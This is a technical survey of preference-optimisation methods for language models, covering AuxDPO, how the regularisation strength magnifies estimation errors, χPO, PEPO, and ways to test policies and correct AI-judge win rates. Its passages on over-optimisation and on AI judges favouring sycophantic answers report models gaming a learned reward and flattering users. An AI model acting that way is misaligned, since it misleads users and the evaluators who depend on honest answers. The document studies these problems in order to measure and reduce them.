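$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AuxDPO}} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\Delta_i + \delta_{i,w} - \delta_{i,l}\big) + \lambda\left\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\delta_{i,w}\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,w}) + \delta_{i,l}\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,l})\big)\right\|^2.$$

Here $\delta_{i,w}$ and $\delta_{i,l}$ are the auxiliary variables for the chosen and rejected responses in pair $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the pair's implicit reward difference. The notation omits the prompts. Without the penalty, training could fit all the votes by adjusting only the auxiliary variables, leaving the policy unchanged. The developer discards these variables after training.

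### What the local analysis proves

Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently large $\beta$, AuxDPO's solution is as close as desired to the two-stage one. They do not say how large $\beta$ must be for a particular network. In the example, the local formula gives −0.25 at $\beta = 2$, where the exact optimum is −0.33, and −0.50 at $\beta = 1$, about half the exact −1.0.

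Their simulation shows this gap. The table gives $\theta$ and the average reward for two mixes of comparisons, one of which compares responses 1 and 3 ten times as often as each other pair. The DPO results match $\beta = 1$, for which the exact two-stage optimum has an average reward of 1.42.

| Method | Mostly 1 and 3: $\theta$ | Average reward | Equal mix: $\theta$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
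| DPO | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.97 | −0.10 | 1.03 |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.20 | −0.50 | 1.20 |

AuxDPO gives the same answer for both mixes, as intended, but achieves only about half of the available gain in reward.

AuxDPO's guarantee assumes a large $\beta$, but the DPO failure it addresses also occurs when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, if the data compare only answers 1 and 3, DPO learns to answer 1 almost every time, for an average reward of about 1. Two-stage training with the true reward would answer 2 almost every time, for an average reward of about 2.

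AuxDPO corrects for uneven comparisons, but the guarantee also requires enough comparisons to link the responses. If judges compare only responses 1 and 3, then for any value of $\theta$, some $\delta_3$ fits the votes, so the data no longer determine the policy.

The proof assumes that there are far more possible responses than parameters, which leaves many ways to satisfy the condition on $\delta$. A real dataset has far fewer responses than an 8-billion-parameter model has parameters, so the gradients for those responses are probably linearly independent. If they are, the penalty is exactly zero only when every $\delta$ is zero, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Gopalan and colleagues instead apply a soft penalty to each batch and add a small term that keeps the variables away from zero. This may work well in practice, but the proof no longer covers it. The penalty also involves an average over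 the reference policy's responses, which they estimate from the dataset, whose responses may come from other models.

### Results on language models

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model either on UltraFeedback or on 80% of the benchmark, pairing each correct answer with an incorrect one and testing on the remaining 20%. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

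| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

Training on MMLU-Pro leaves about 2,400 questions for testing, so each figure in the last column has a standard error of about 1 point from the choice of questions. AuxDPO's lead over DPO is well above that. The lead is larger after training on UltraFeedback, where DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects reported and AuxDPO raised it in all ten.

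A second test measured how often a model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of three models, two benchmarks and two kinds of training data. Gopalan and colleagues also varied how much of each network they trained. They report that AuxDPO had a significant advantage over DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights, the settings in which a limited policy class should do the most harm.

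It is unclear whether AuxDPO's gains come from correcting misspecification. The 12-point lead after training on UltraFeedback came when the whole network was fine-tuned, and a whole network should be flexible enough to fit most of its training pairs. The implementation also limits each auxiliary variable to between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by $\beta$. If $\beta$ was 0.1, a common choice, the variables could change the predicted log-odds for a pair by at most 0.2. Such a small change could hardly correct a badly misspecified reward, so the gains may come partly from how the extra terms affect optimisation.

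The experiments did not include two-stage training, so they don't show whether AuxDPO moved the policy towards the two-stage solution. Correct answers on MMLU-Pro also don't test how well a method estimates a preference distribution, because every label is certain. AuxDPO also needs the reference model's gradients during training, which increased memory use on most of the GPUs from about 29 to 82 GiB.

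No independent group appears to have replicated the AuxDPO results. Shi et al. and Swamy et al. provide separate evidence that DPO can estimate rewards less accurately than a reward model, but neither tested AuxDPO. In his talk, Gopalan claimed only that the method can alleviate "some, if not all" of the problems he described.

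## Setting the regularisation strength, and what it does to estimation errors

A developer who has chosen the labels and the loss still has to set $\beta$, which determines how strongly the policy acts on the estimated preferences. If $p$ is the estimated share of judges who prefer A to B, the optimal policy from the DPO derivation satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

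The policy's odds between two answers are the preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$, multiplied by the reference policy's odds. They match the preference odds on every pair only if $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives both answers in each pair equal probability. With such a reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a 60/40 preference for answer A over answer B has odds of 1.5, and $1.5^{10}$ is about 58, so the policy chooses A over B 98% of the time.

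An uneven reference can have the opposite effect. If the reference gives A only 5% of the time, the same vote raises A to 7% at $\beta = 1$ and 75% at $\beta = 0.1$. A $\beta$ of about 0.12 would happen to give 60% here, but it would distort other pairs.

### Errors grow by the same factor

An error of $e$ in the estimated log-odds becomes an error of $e/\beta$ in the policy's log-odds. Suppose opinion is evenly divided between two answers, but the estimate puts support for one of them at 53%. The table shows how often the policy gives that answer, assuming the reference model gives both equally often.

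| Estimated share | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 53% | 56% | 77% | 92% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

An error of 3 percentage points is easy to make. It is one standard error for a pair with about 280 votes, and most pairs get far fewer. A slight preference for longer answers, shared among annotators, would produce an error of the same size. If the error comes only from sampling, reducing $\beta$ to a tenth of its value requires 100 times as many labels to keep the policy equally accurate.

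Estimation errors do the most damage when preferences are almost evenly split. At $\beta = 0.1$, overestimating an 80% share as 83% changes almost nothing, because the policy gives the majority's answer nearly every time either way.

### Preference collapse and matching

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this distortion an algorithmic bias because it remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the policy virtually ignores minority preferences. They analyse two-stage RLHF, but DPO aims for the same optimal policy.

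Their main concern is the reference policy. When they sampled two responses to a prompt, the reference model often made one overwhelmingly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. They suspect this is partly due to length, since each added token lowers a response's probability. They also show that replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence does not remove the bias, and that a small $\beta$ makes it worse.

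To find a penalty without this bias, they start from the policy they want, in which each response has a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. For a fixed prompt, let the policy maximise $\sum_i \pi_i\,[r_i + R(\pi_i)]$, where $R$ is the unknown penalty term. At the maximum, $r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i)$ must be the same for every response. In the desired policy, $r_i$ equals $\log \pi_i$ plus a constant, so

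$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + \text{constant}.$$

The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating gives $R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + C_2/\pi$, and neither constant affects which policy is best. The preference-matching regulariser is therefore $-\log \pi$, whose average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. This is the same as a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ and a reference that gives every response equal probability.

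Applying the regulariser directly made the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model generate nonsense. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, which allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. Even if every sensible answer had a reward 20 higher than every meaningless string, each would be only 500 million times as likely, and meaningless strings would still be more likely overall because there are so many more of them.

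Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new regulariser only to responses whose probability under the reference exceeds a threshold, and keep the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. They tested this version with PPO, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's HH dataset. For pairs of generated responses, they measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

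A divergence of 1.57 is still large. A policy would have that divergence on a pair if it always chose the response that the reward model favours only 21% of the time. The improvement also had drawbacks, as the Llama model's average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens and its perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. When Xiao and colleagues varied $\beta$, they also divided the rewards in the target by $\beta$, so the tests do not measure how well the method stops a small $\beta$ from amplifying estimation errors.

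Matching the probabilities of individual texts is also different from matching opinions. Suppose 1,000 possible phrasings recommend coffee, 10 recommend tea, and all have the same reward. The matching policy gives each phrasing the same probability, so it recommends coffee 99% of the time.

### When the majority's answer is the aim

Developers often want the model to pick the better answer, and a policy that matches the judges' votes repeats the minority's mistakes. If 40% of judges choose the wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the policy's error rate from 40% to 2%. Xiao and colleagues accept this objection to matching for such questions, and ask for matching only where there is no single correct answer and the response depends on opinion or preference.

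Matching does not necessarily serve the minority, even on questions of taste. With a 60/40 split and no information about which side a user is on, a matching policy gives users the answer they prefer $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, while always giving the majority's answer would satisfy 60% of them. Matching makes more sense when people use many answers together, for example to simulate a survey or generate varied ideas. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the proportions matter more than which dish is more popular.

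A small $\beta$ therefore suits factual questions and tasks with a clear standard of quality, provided the estimate ranks the right answer first. A $\beta$ near 1 suits questions where the answers should reflect the spread of opinion, although the reference model can still distort the result. If a dataset contains both kinds of task, no single $\beta$ will suit all of it.

### Over-optimisation

Even a developer who wants only the best answer can set $\beta$ too low. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among thousands of equally good answers, and the errors in their estimated rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. Training favours the answers with the highest estimates, so the estimated reward of the policy's output is too high by $s^2/\beta$ on average. With $s = 0.25$, this is 0.06 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.63 at $\beta = 0.1$. True quality doesn't change in this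 example, because the answers are equally good, but it falls if the overestimated answers are worse than the others, which is a particular risk outside the data.

This decline is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for separate reward models. They used one "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained a second model on its labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised against the second model.

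DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each with seven values of $\beta$. As the KL divergence from the reference increased, the win rate first rose and then fell. In runs with a weak penalty, performance often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the smallest model was the most prone.

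A formula from the work on reward models fitted these results well. It gives the win rate as $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, but a developer has to train and evaluate several policies to fit $a$ and $b$.

Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the win rate and either the loss or how accurately the implicit reward ranked the pairs, so these statistics were little help in predicting the decline in win rate. A length penalty did not prevent the decline. Win rates at first rose as the chosen responses became less probable, so likelihood displacement alone does not show that training has gone too far.

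### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Pessimistic methods account for uncertainty by making the policy more conservative about responses for which the data provide little information. Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that the KL penalty is too weak to do this because it still allows a policy far from the reference.

Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with $\phi(z) = z + \log z$:

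$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\phi(\rho_w) - \phi(\rho_l)]\big)\big],$$

where $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the probabilities that the trained policy gives to the chosen and rejected responses, each divided by the response's probability under the reference. The full version also limits the size of the difference inside $\sigma$. The change adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the policy's average ratio $C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, this penalty keeps the ratio for any one response to at most on the order of 10, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty alone.

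The chi-squared penalty is a natural choice because $C_\pi$ is a measure of coverage. Like the largest ratio used earlier, it limits how far the reward error $e$ can grow under the new policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|e| \le \sqrt{C_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. Half the time, the reference gives a safe response with a reward of 0.5, and nearly half the time it gives a poor one with a reward of 0. It rarely gives the other two. The developer knows that one of these has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which. With 100 comparisons, each rare response has a probability of 0.5%, and there is a 13% chance that neither appears in the data. If neither appears, the votes provide no evidence of which is better, and the estimate may favour the wrong one.

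The table shows what happens if it does. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.26, compared with 0.50 for always giving the safe response.

| $\beta$ | DPO: wrong favourite | DPO: true reward | χPO: wrong favourite | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.36 | 1% | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 2% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | over 99% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.47 |
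| 0.01 | over 99% | 0.00 | 24% | 0.38 |

DPO does slightly better at large $\beta$, where both methods stay too close to the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO is already worse than the reference model, while χPO is close to its best. χPO can still over-optimise, but it works across a much wider range of settings.

The general guarantee compares χPO's policy with any other policy $\pi^*$. Up to constant factors, the shortfall in average reward is at most

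$$\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}\,\varepsilon} + \beta\, C_{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ reflects the squared estimation error and falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ labels. The second term is the cost of too much caution and the third the cost of too little. The bound depends on how well the data cover $\pi^*$, not on the global coverage that DPO needs.

The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy class contains the optimal regularised policy, that implicit rewards are bounded and that the compared responses came from the reference policy. The constant inside $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so the bound is a better guide to how the error changes with $n$ than to its size.

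χPO is not a way to match votes. At $\beta = 1$ with an even reference, it turns an 80/20 vote into a 67/33 policy.

### Pessimism from disagreement between models

Many datasets violate the assumption about where the responses came from. Several models, including GPT-4, wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, and a developer cannot look up the probabilities that a proprietary model assigned to its responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) instead measures uncertainty by the disagreement between models.

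PEPO splits the dataset into $L$ separate parts and trains a policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. It then adjusts the policies to a common scale and gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of them assigns. Suppose three policies give a rare answer 60%, 2% and 1% of the time and a familiar answer the rest of the time. Without the adjustment, the lowest values are 1% for the rare answer and 40% for the familiar one, so the combined policy gives the rare answer about 2% of the time. Averaging the three policies would give 21%.

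Nobody can calculate these minimums for every possible text, so PEPO samples a response from one policy and accepts or rejects it. The chance of acceptance is the lowest probability any of the policies assigns to the response, divided by the probability assigned by the policy it was sampled from. In this example PEPO accepts 41% of samples, and it would accept fewer if the policies disagreed more. A faster approximation combines the policies token by token.

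Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's shortfall depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, and the developer doesn't need to know the data distribution or the degree of coverage. But the proof applies only to a finite table of prompts and responses with no sharing between them, and the required number of labels grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. For one prompt, ten responses and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem also requires 27 policies, whereas two or three were enough to prevent the decline in the experiments.

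The experiments used UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply on every base model tested. Stopping when the validation loss was lowest did not select the best checkpoint. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off.

At each method's best checkpoint, PEPO reached 76.1% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, χPO 70.7% and DPO with an added imitation term 69.7%. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, they reached 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4% respectively. The standard errors are about 1.5 points. The data violate χPO's assumption, which favours PEPO in this comparison, although many developers have data that violate it too. PEPO generates answers more slowly than DPO because it has to run several policies.

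### Choosing β from the estimation error

None of this work provides a practical rule for choosing $\beta$. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to select the best value from data, because that value depends on unknown rewards and coverage. Calculating how much a given $\beta$ magnifies estimation errors still gives a reasonable starting range for DPO.

The developer first measures the typical error $s$ in the estimated log-odds by training a preliminary policy, sampling pairs of responses from it, and collecting many votes on each pair. The pairs should come from the trained policy because errors there may be larger than on the original data. Suppose 200 fairly evenly matched pairs get 50 votes each, and the mean squared difference between the predicted and observed log-odds is 0.12. With 50 votes, an evenly split pair has a sampling variance of about 0.08 in its observed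 log-odds. Subtracting this leaves 0.04, so $s = \sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$.

A check that takes less compute is to train one model on each half of the data and compare their estimates. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the estimate from the full dataset is about half the standard deviation of the difference. But this misses any bias that both halves share, such as a preference for long answers.

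The developer should next decide how large an error the policy may show and how decisive it needs to be. If a typical error may shift an even split to 60/40 at most, then $s/\beta$ must be at most $\ln 1.5 = 0.405$, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.49. If the policy should give the majority's answer at least 95% of the time where the vote is 80/20 and the reference favours neither answer, $\beta$ must be at most $1.386/2.944 = 0.47$.

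No $\beta$ meets both requirements in this example, so the developer has to relax one of them or improve the estimate. If the error comes from sampling, four times as many labels would halve $s$ and lower the minimum $\beta$ to 0.25. χPO's guarantee leads to the same scaling, with a recommended $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the coverage is unknown. If most of the error is a shared bias, lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows would only magnify that bias.

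A developer who wants only the majority's answer can use a smaller $\beta$, because larger errors are acceptable on close questions, where choosing the wrong side does little harm. The final step is to train with several values around the calculated range, save checkpoints from early in the first pass through the data, and compare the resulting models' answers. If two settings do about equally well, the larger $\beta$ is safer because it magnifies undetected errors less.

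## Testing the trained policy for estimation bias

Comparing two models' answers shows which model people prefer, but not whether either has estimated their preferences correctly, so developers need other tests for that. The easiest ones only score existing responses, so it makes sense to run them before tests that require new training or new human judgements.

### Calibration against vote shares

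A DPO policy implies that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. The policy is calibrated if, among the pairs where this probability is 70%, $y_1$ gets 70% of the votes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a short program for checking calibration, which sorts predictions into ten bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed share. The order of the two responses must not depend on the label, because if the chosen response always comes first, the observed share is 100% in every bin.

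Errors within a bin can cancel out. If the policy predicts 70% for two equally large groups of pairs, and the true shares are 90% and 50%, the bin looks perfect. Held-out pairs with many votes each expose these errors, but their vote shares are themselves uncertain. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) shows that the expected squared error of a share from $k$ randomly drawn annotators is at most $1/(4k)$. With ten votes, the typical error can be as large as 16 percentage points. The developer can subtract this sampling error. If $s_i$ is the observed share on pair $i$, the average over all $N$ pairs of

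$$\big(\sigma(\Delta_i) - s_i\big)^2 - \frac{s_i(1-s_i)}{k-1}$$

estimates the mean squared error of the predictions. If the first term averages 0.030 and the second 0.020, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.010}$, or 10 points.

Few datasets have enough votes per pair for this test. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives this as its reason for collecting up to ten labels per prompt from Gemini 2.5 Flash instead. Calibration against those labels measures agreement with Gemini rather than with people.

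The pattern of errors can suggest their cause. If pairs with a prediction of 90% have a true share of 75%, the estimated log-odds are twice as large as they should be, and the policy moves as far from the reference as it would with correct estimates and half the $\beta$. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) adjusts overconfident preference models by histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the observed share in its bin. Binning corrects the reported probabilities but would not change a DPO policy's outputs. The test applies only to losses that target the log-odds, so an IPO policy would fail it even after reaching IPO's own target.

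Calibration cannot reveal a bias that the held-out voters share with the training annotators. If both groups prefer longer responses, for example, a policy that has learned this preference will predict the held-out votes correctly. Some of the held-out votes should therefore come from people the developer has reason to trust more, and some of the response pairs should come from the trained policy.

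### Ranking accuracy

When each pair has only one label, developers can still measure how often the model ranks the two responses correctly. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, and it also depends on the reference policy.

In 2024, Chen, Malladi and colleagues reported in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that widely used preference-trained models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO, for example, ranked 42% of pairs correctly on the AlpacaFarm validation set, or 54% after adjusting for length. The researchers calculated that a policy that minimised the DPO loss perfectly would have a median ranking accuracy of 98–99% over a range of $\beta$. They also trained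 a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH with DPO. At its lowest validation loss, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly.

Those models are now old, and their low scores are weak evidence of biased estimates. If the reference makes the rejected response $e^c$ times as probable as the chosen one, DPO reverses the order only when $\Delta$ exceeds $\beta c$. With $c = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, more than 73% of votes must favour the chosen response. A policy that correctly estimates a 70% vote on that pair would still count as wrong. The calculated ideal is also too high, because it treats a unanimous vote as near-certainty.

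In more recent tests, ranking accuracy depends heavily on the kind of pair. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) found in *AMaPO* that four DPO models of 7 to 8 billion parameters ranked 65–82% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses, accuracy was 90–92% when the preferred response had the better style, 55–59% when the styles matched, and 13–19% when it had the worse style, so style usually outweighed content when the two conflicted. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, against 70.0% for a strong separate reward model.

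Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two kinds of reward more directly by training both from the same six language models. After training on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards ranked 64.6% of held-out pairs correctly, while separate reward models ranked 75.2% correctly. On mathematics and code, the implicit rewards were more accurate, at 72.0% against 62.1%.

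The proposed explanation is that an implicit reward depends more on the exact words than a separate reward model does. In a controlled test, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. The implicit rewards ranked every pair correctly in the original wording but only about 2% of pairs after paraphrasing, while separate reward models made no errors on either. Training had raised the probability of particular tokens and could lower the probability of the same opinion worded differently. A developer can check for this dependence on wording by paraphrasing both responses in each held-out pair and scoring them again.

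Ranking accuracy cannot reach 100% against single votes when judges disagree. If judges split 70/30 on each pair, even a perfect estimate matches only 70% of the votes. Ranking accuracy also ignores the strength of a preference, so an estimate of 99% counts as correct for a pair that judges split 60/40. A correct ranking also doesn't rule out likelihood displacement. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but win rate later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

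### Matched pairs

The RM-Bench results show that style can mislead a policy, but style covers many attributes. Testing the policy on pairs of responses that differ in only one attribute can show which attributes mislead it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen the attribute, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites and left out the original answer, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. Three people judged each pair.

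Overall, reward models and AI judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The human votes were essential for distinguishing bias from preferences that people share. Models favoured the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. AI judges chose the sycophantic version 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

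For a DPO policy, the average $\Delta$ over the matched pairs measures how much training has increased the preference for the attribute, in log-odds. The developer can compare it with the log-odds of the human votes. With 100 pairs and one vote on each, the human share has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the comparison can detect only large biases. Because implicit rewards are sensitive to wording, several rewrites of each answer are better than one. The developer also needs to control for other attributes, such as length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses 500 pairs for each bias and, except when testing length itself, keeps only pairs in which the rejected response is at most twice as long as the chosen one.

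Measuring the held-out gap from Ferrara and colleagues doesn't require rewriting responses, but a pair is informative about an attribute only if exactly one of its two responses has it. In MultiPref, 59% of judgments met this condition for length and 26% for formatting.

None of these scores include biases that the reference policy already had, because the implicit reward measures only changes from the reference. The developer has to test the policy's answers to find those biases. *SWAY* (2026) tests for sycophancy by adding a presupposition to a prompt, once in favour of a position and once against it, with the same facts in both. If the answer changes with the user's stance, the stance caused the change. The tester doesn't need to know which position is true, which avoids a difficulty with penalising agreement during training.

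### Retraining on changed data

Matched pairs detect a lean towards an attribute but do not show where it came from. Retraining can help, at greater cost.

If the policy class can express the judges' preferences and there are enough labels, changing how often each pair appears does not change the solution. A developer can test this by training once on the original data and once with some kinds of pairs counted several times, then comparing $\Delta$ on the same held-out pairs. Training on two random resamples of the original data shows how much $\Delta$ varies by chance. In Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example, changing the pair frequencies reversed the policy's preference between the two best responses.

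Such a shift can also occur when groups of annotators disagree, because the Borda count depends on which responses are compared. Training a separate, flexible reward model on both versions of the data helps distinguish the two causes. Its estimates should be stable if the policy class caused the shift, but they will shift too if the votes do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Training only a small set of added weights makes the policy class more limited, so the test may show a problem that full training would not have.

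Training on one source of labels at a time can show which source a bias comes from, as in the test for sycophancy on Olmo 3's data. Neither kind of retraining reveals a bias that all the labels share.

A developer who has trusted votes to measure against can separate sampling error from lasting bias by varying the amount of training data. Suppose the mean squared error in the log-odds is 0.10 after training on 10,000 pairs and 0.07 after training on 20,000. If doubling the data halves the sampling error, then sampling error accounts for 0.06 of the original 0.10. The remaining 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2 in the log-odds, would persist even with unlimited data.

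### Diversity on contested questions

The developer can then ask the policy the same contested question many times, at a sampling temperature of 1, and count how often it takes each position. One-sided answers do not show that the estimate is wrong, because a small $\beta$ can cause preference collapse even when the estimate is right. The effects of $\beta$ and the reference have to come out first. If every phrasing of a position has the same reward, the estimated log-odds of preferring position A to position B are

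$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right].$$

Suppose the trained policy takes position A in 90% of its answers, the reference takes it in 50%, and $\beta = 0.1$. The formula gives 0.22, which corresponds to 55% of people preferring A. If 70% of people prefer A, the policy underestimates support for A, even though its answers look too one-sided.

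With a small $\beta$, the policy may take position A in all 200 samples. The developer can then be 95% confident that B's probability is below about 1.5%, but at $\beta = 0.1$ this implies only that the estimated vote for A is above 60%. If the true vote is 65%, the developer can't tell from this test whether the estimate is correct or far too high, at 99%.

### Correcting an AI judge's win rate

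Most developers also want to know whether people prefer the new policy's answers, and they usually measure this with an AI judge. If the same judge labelled the training data, the win rate will have the same bias as the labels. Suppose the judge favours longer answers by 1 in log-odds, and the policy has learned to write longer answers that are no better. The measured win rate over the reference policy will be 73%, and testing more prompts will make that figure more precise without removing the bias.

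Switching to a closely related judge may not help. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that a judge favours models trained on data generated by the judge itself, by a model from the same family, or by a model where one was derived from the other. An unrelated judge avoids this problem but may share other biases with the first judge, such as a preference for Markdown.

A better remedy is to have people judge some of the same comparisons. Let $q_1$ be how often the AI judge agrees when a person says the new policy won, and $q_0$ how often it agrees when the person says it lost. If $\theta$ is the human win rate, the judge's win rate $\hat p$ is on average $q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$. Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

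$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If the judge gives the policy a 60% win rate and agrees with people 80% of the time, whichever response they prefer, the corrected win rate is $0.40/0.60$, or about 67%. The calculation is the same as for a flip rate of 20%.

This correction requires the judge's agreement rates on wins and losses separately, because overall agreement is not enough. If the judge agrees on 75% of wins and 85% of losses, the same 60% measured win rate becomes 75% after correction. If those two agreement rates are swapped, it becomes 58%.

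The formula also applies when a judge classifies answers, for instance by the position they take on a contested question. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI judge decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with an estimated $q_1$ of 87.1% and $q_0$ of 96.8%. At these rates, the formula leaves a raw figure of 20% almost unchanged but lowers one of 5% to about 2%.

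### How uncertainty about the judge widens the interval

Nobody knows the judge's 80% exactly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right],$$

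where $n$ is the number of AI verdicts, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of human-labelled wins and losses used to measure the judge. The table shows the result for 1,000 AI verdicts, with the human labels divided equally between wins and losses.

| Human labels used to measure the judge | Corrected win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 67% | 62–72% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 60–73% |
| 200 | 67% | 56–78% |

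A random sample of 200 human judgements without an AI judge would give an interval of about 60–73%, so the correction made the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited AI verdicts and a true win rate of 50%, a judge equally accurate in both directions must agree with people more than about 85% of the time for this correction to beat the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval. The 95% intervals for six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena were 18 to 27 points wide.

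*The RAT* (2026), which covers the evaluation of systems that retrieve documents, also concludes that when an AI judge often accepts bad answers, many AI labels cannot replace a modest number of human labels.

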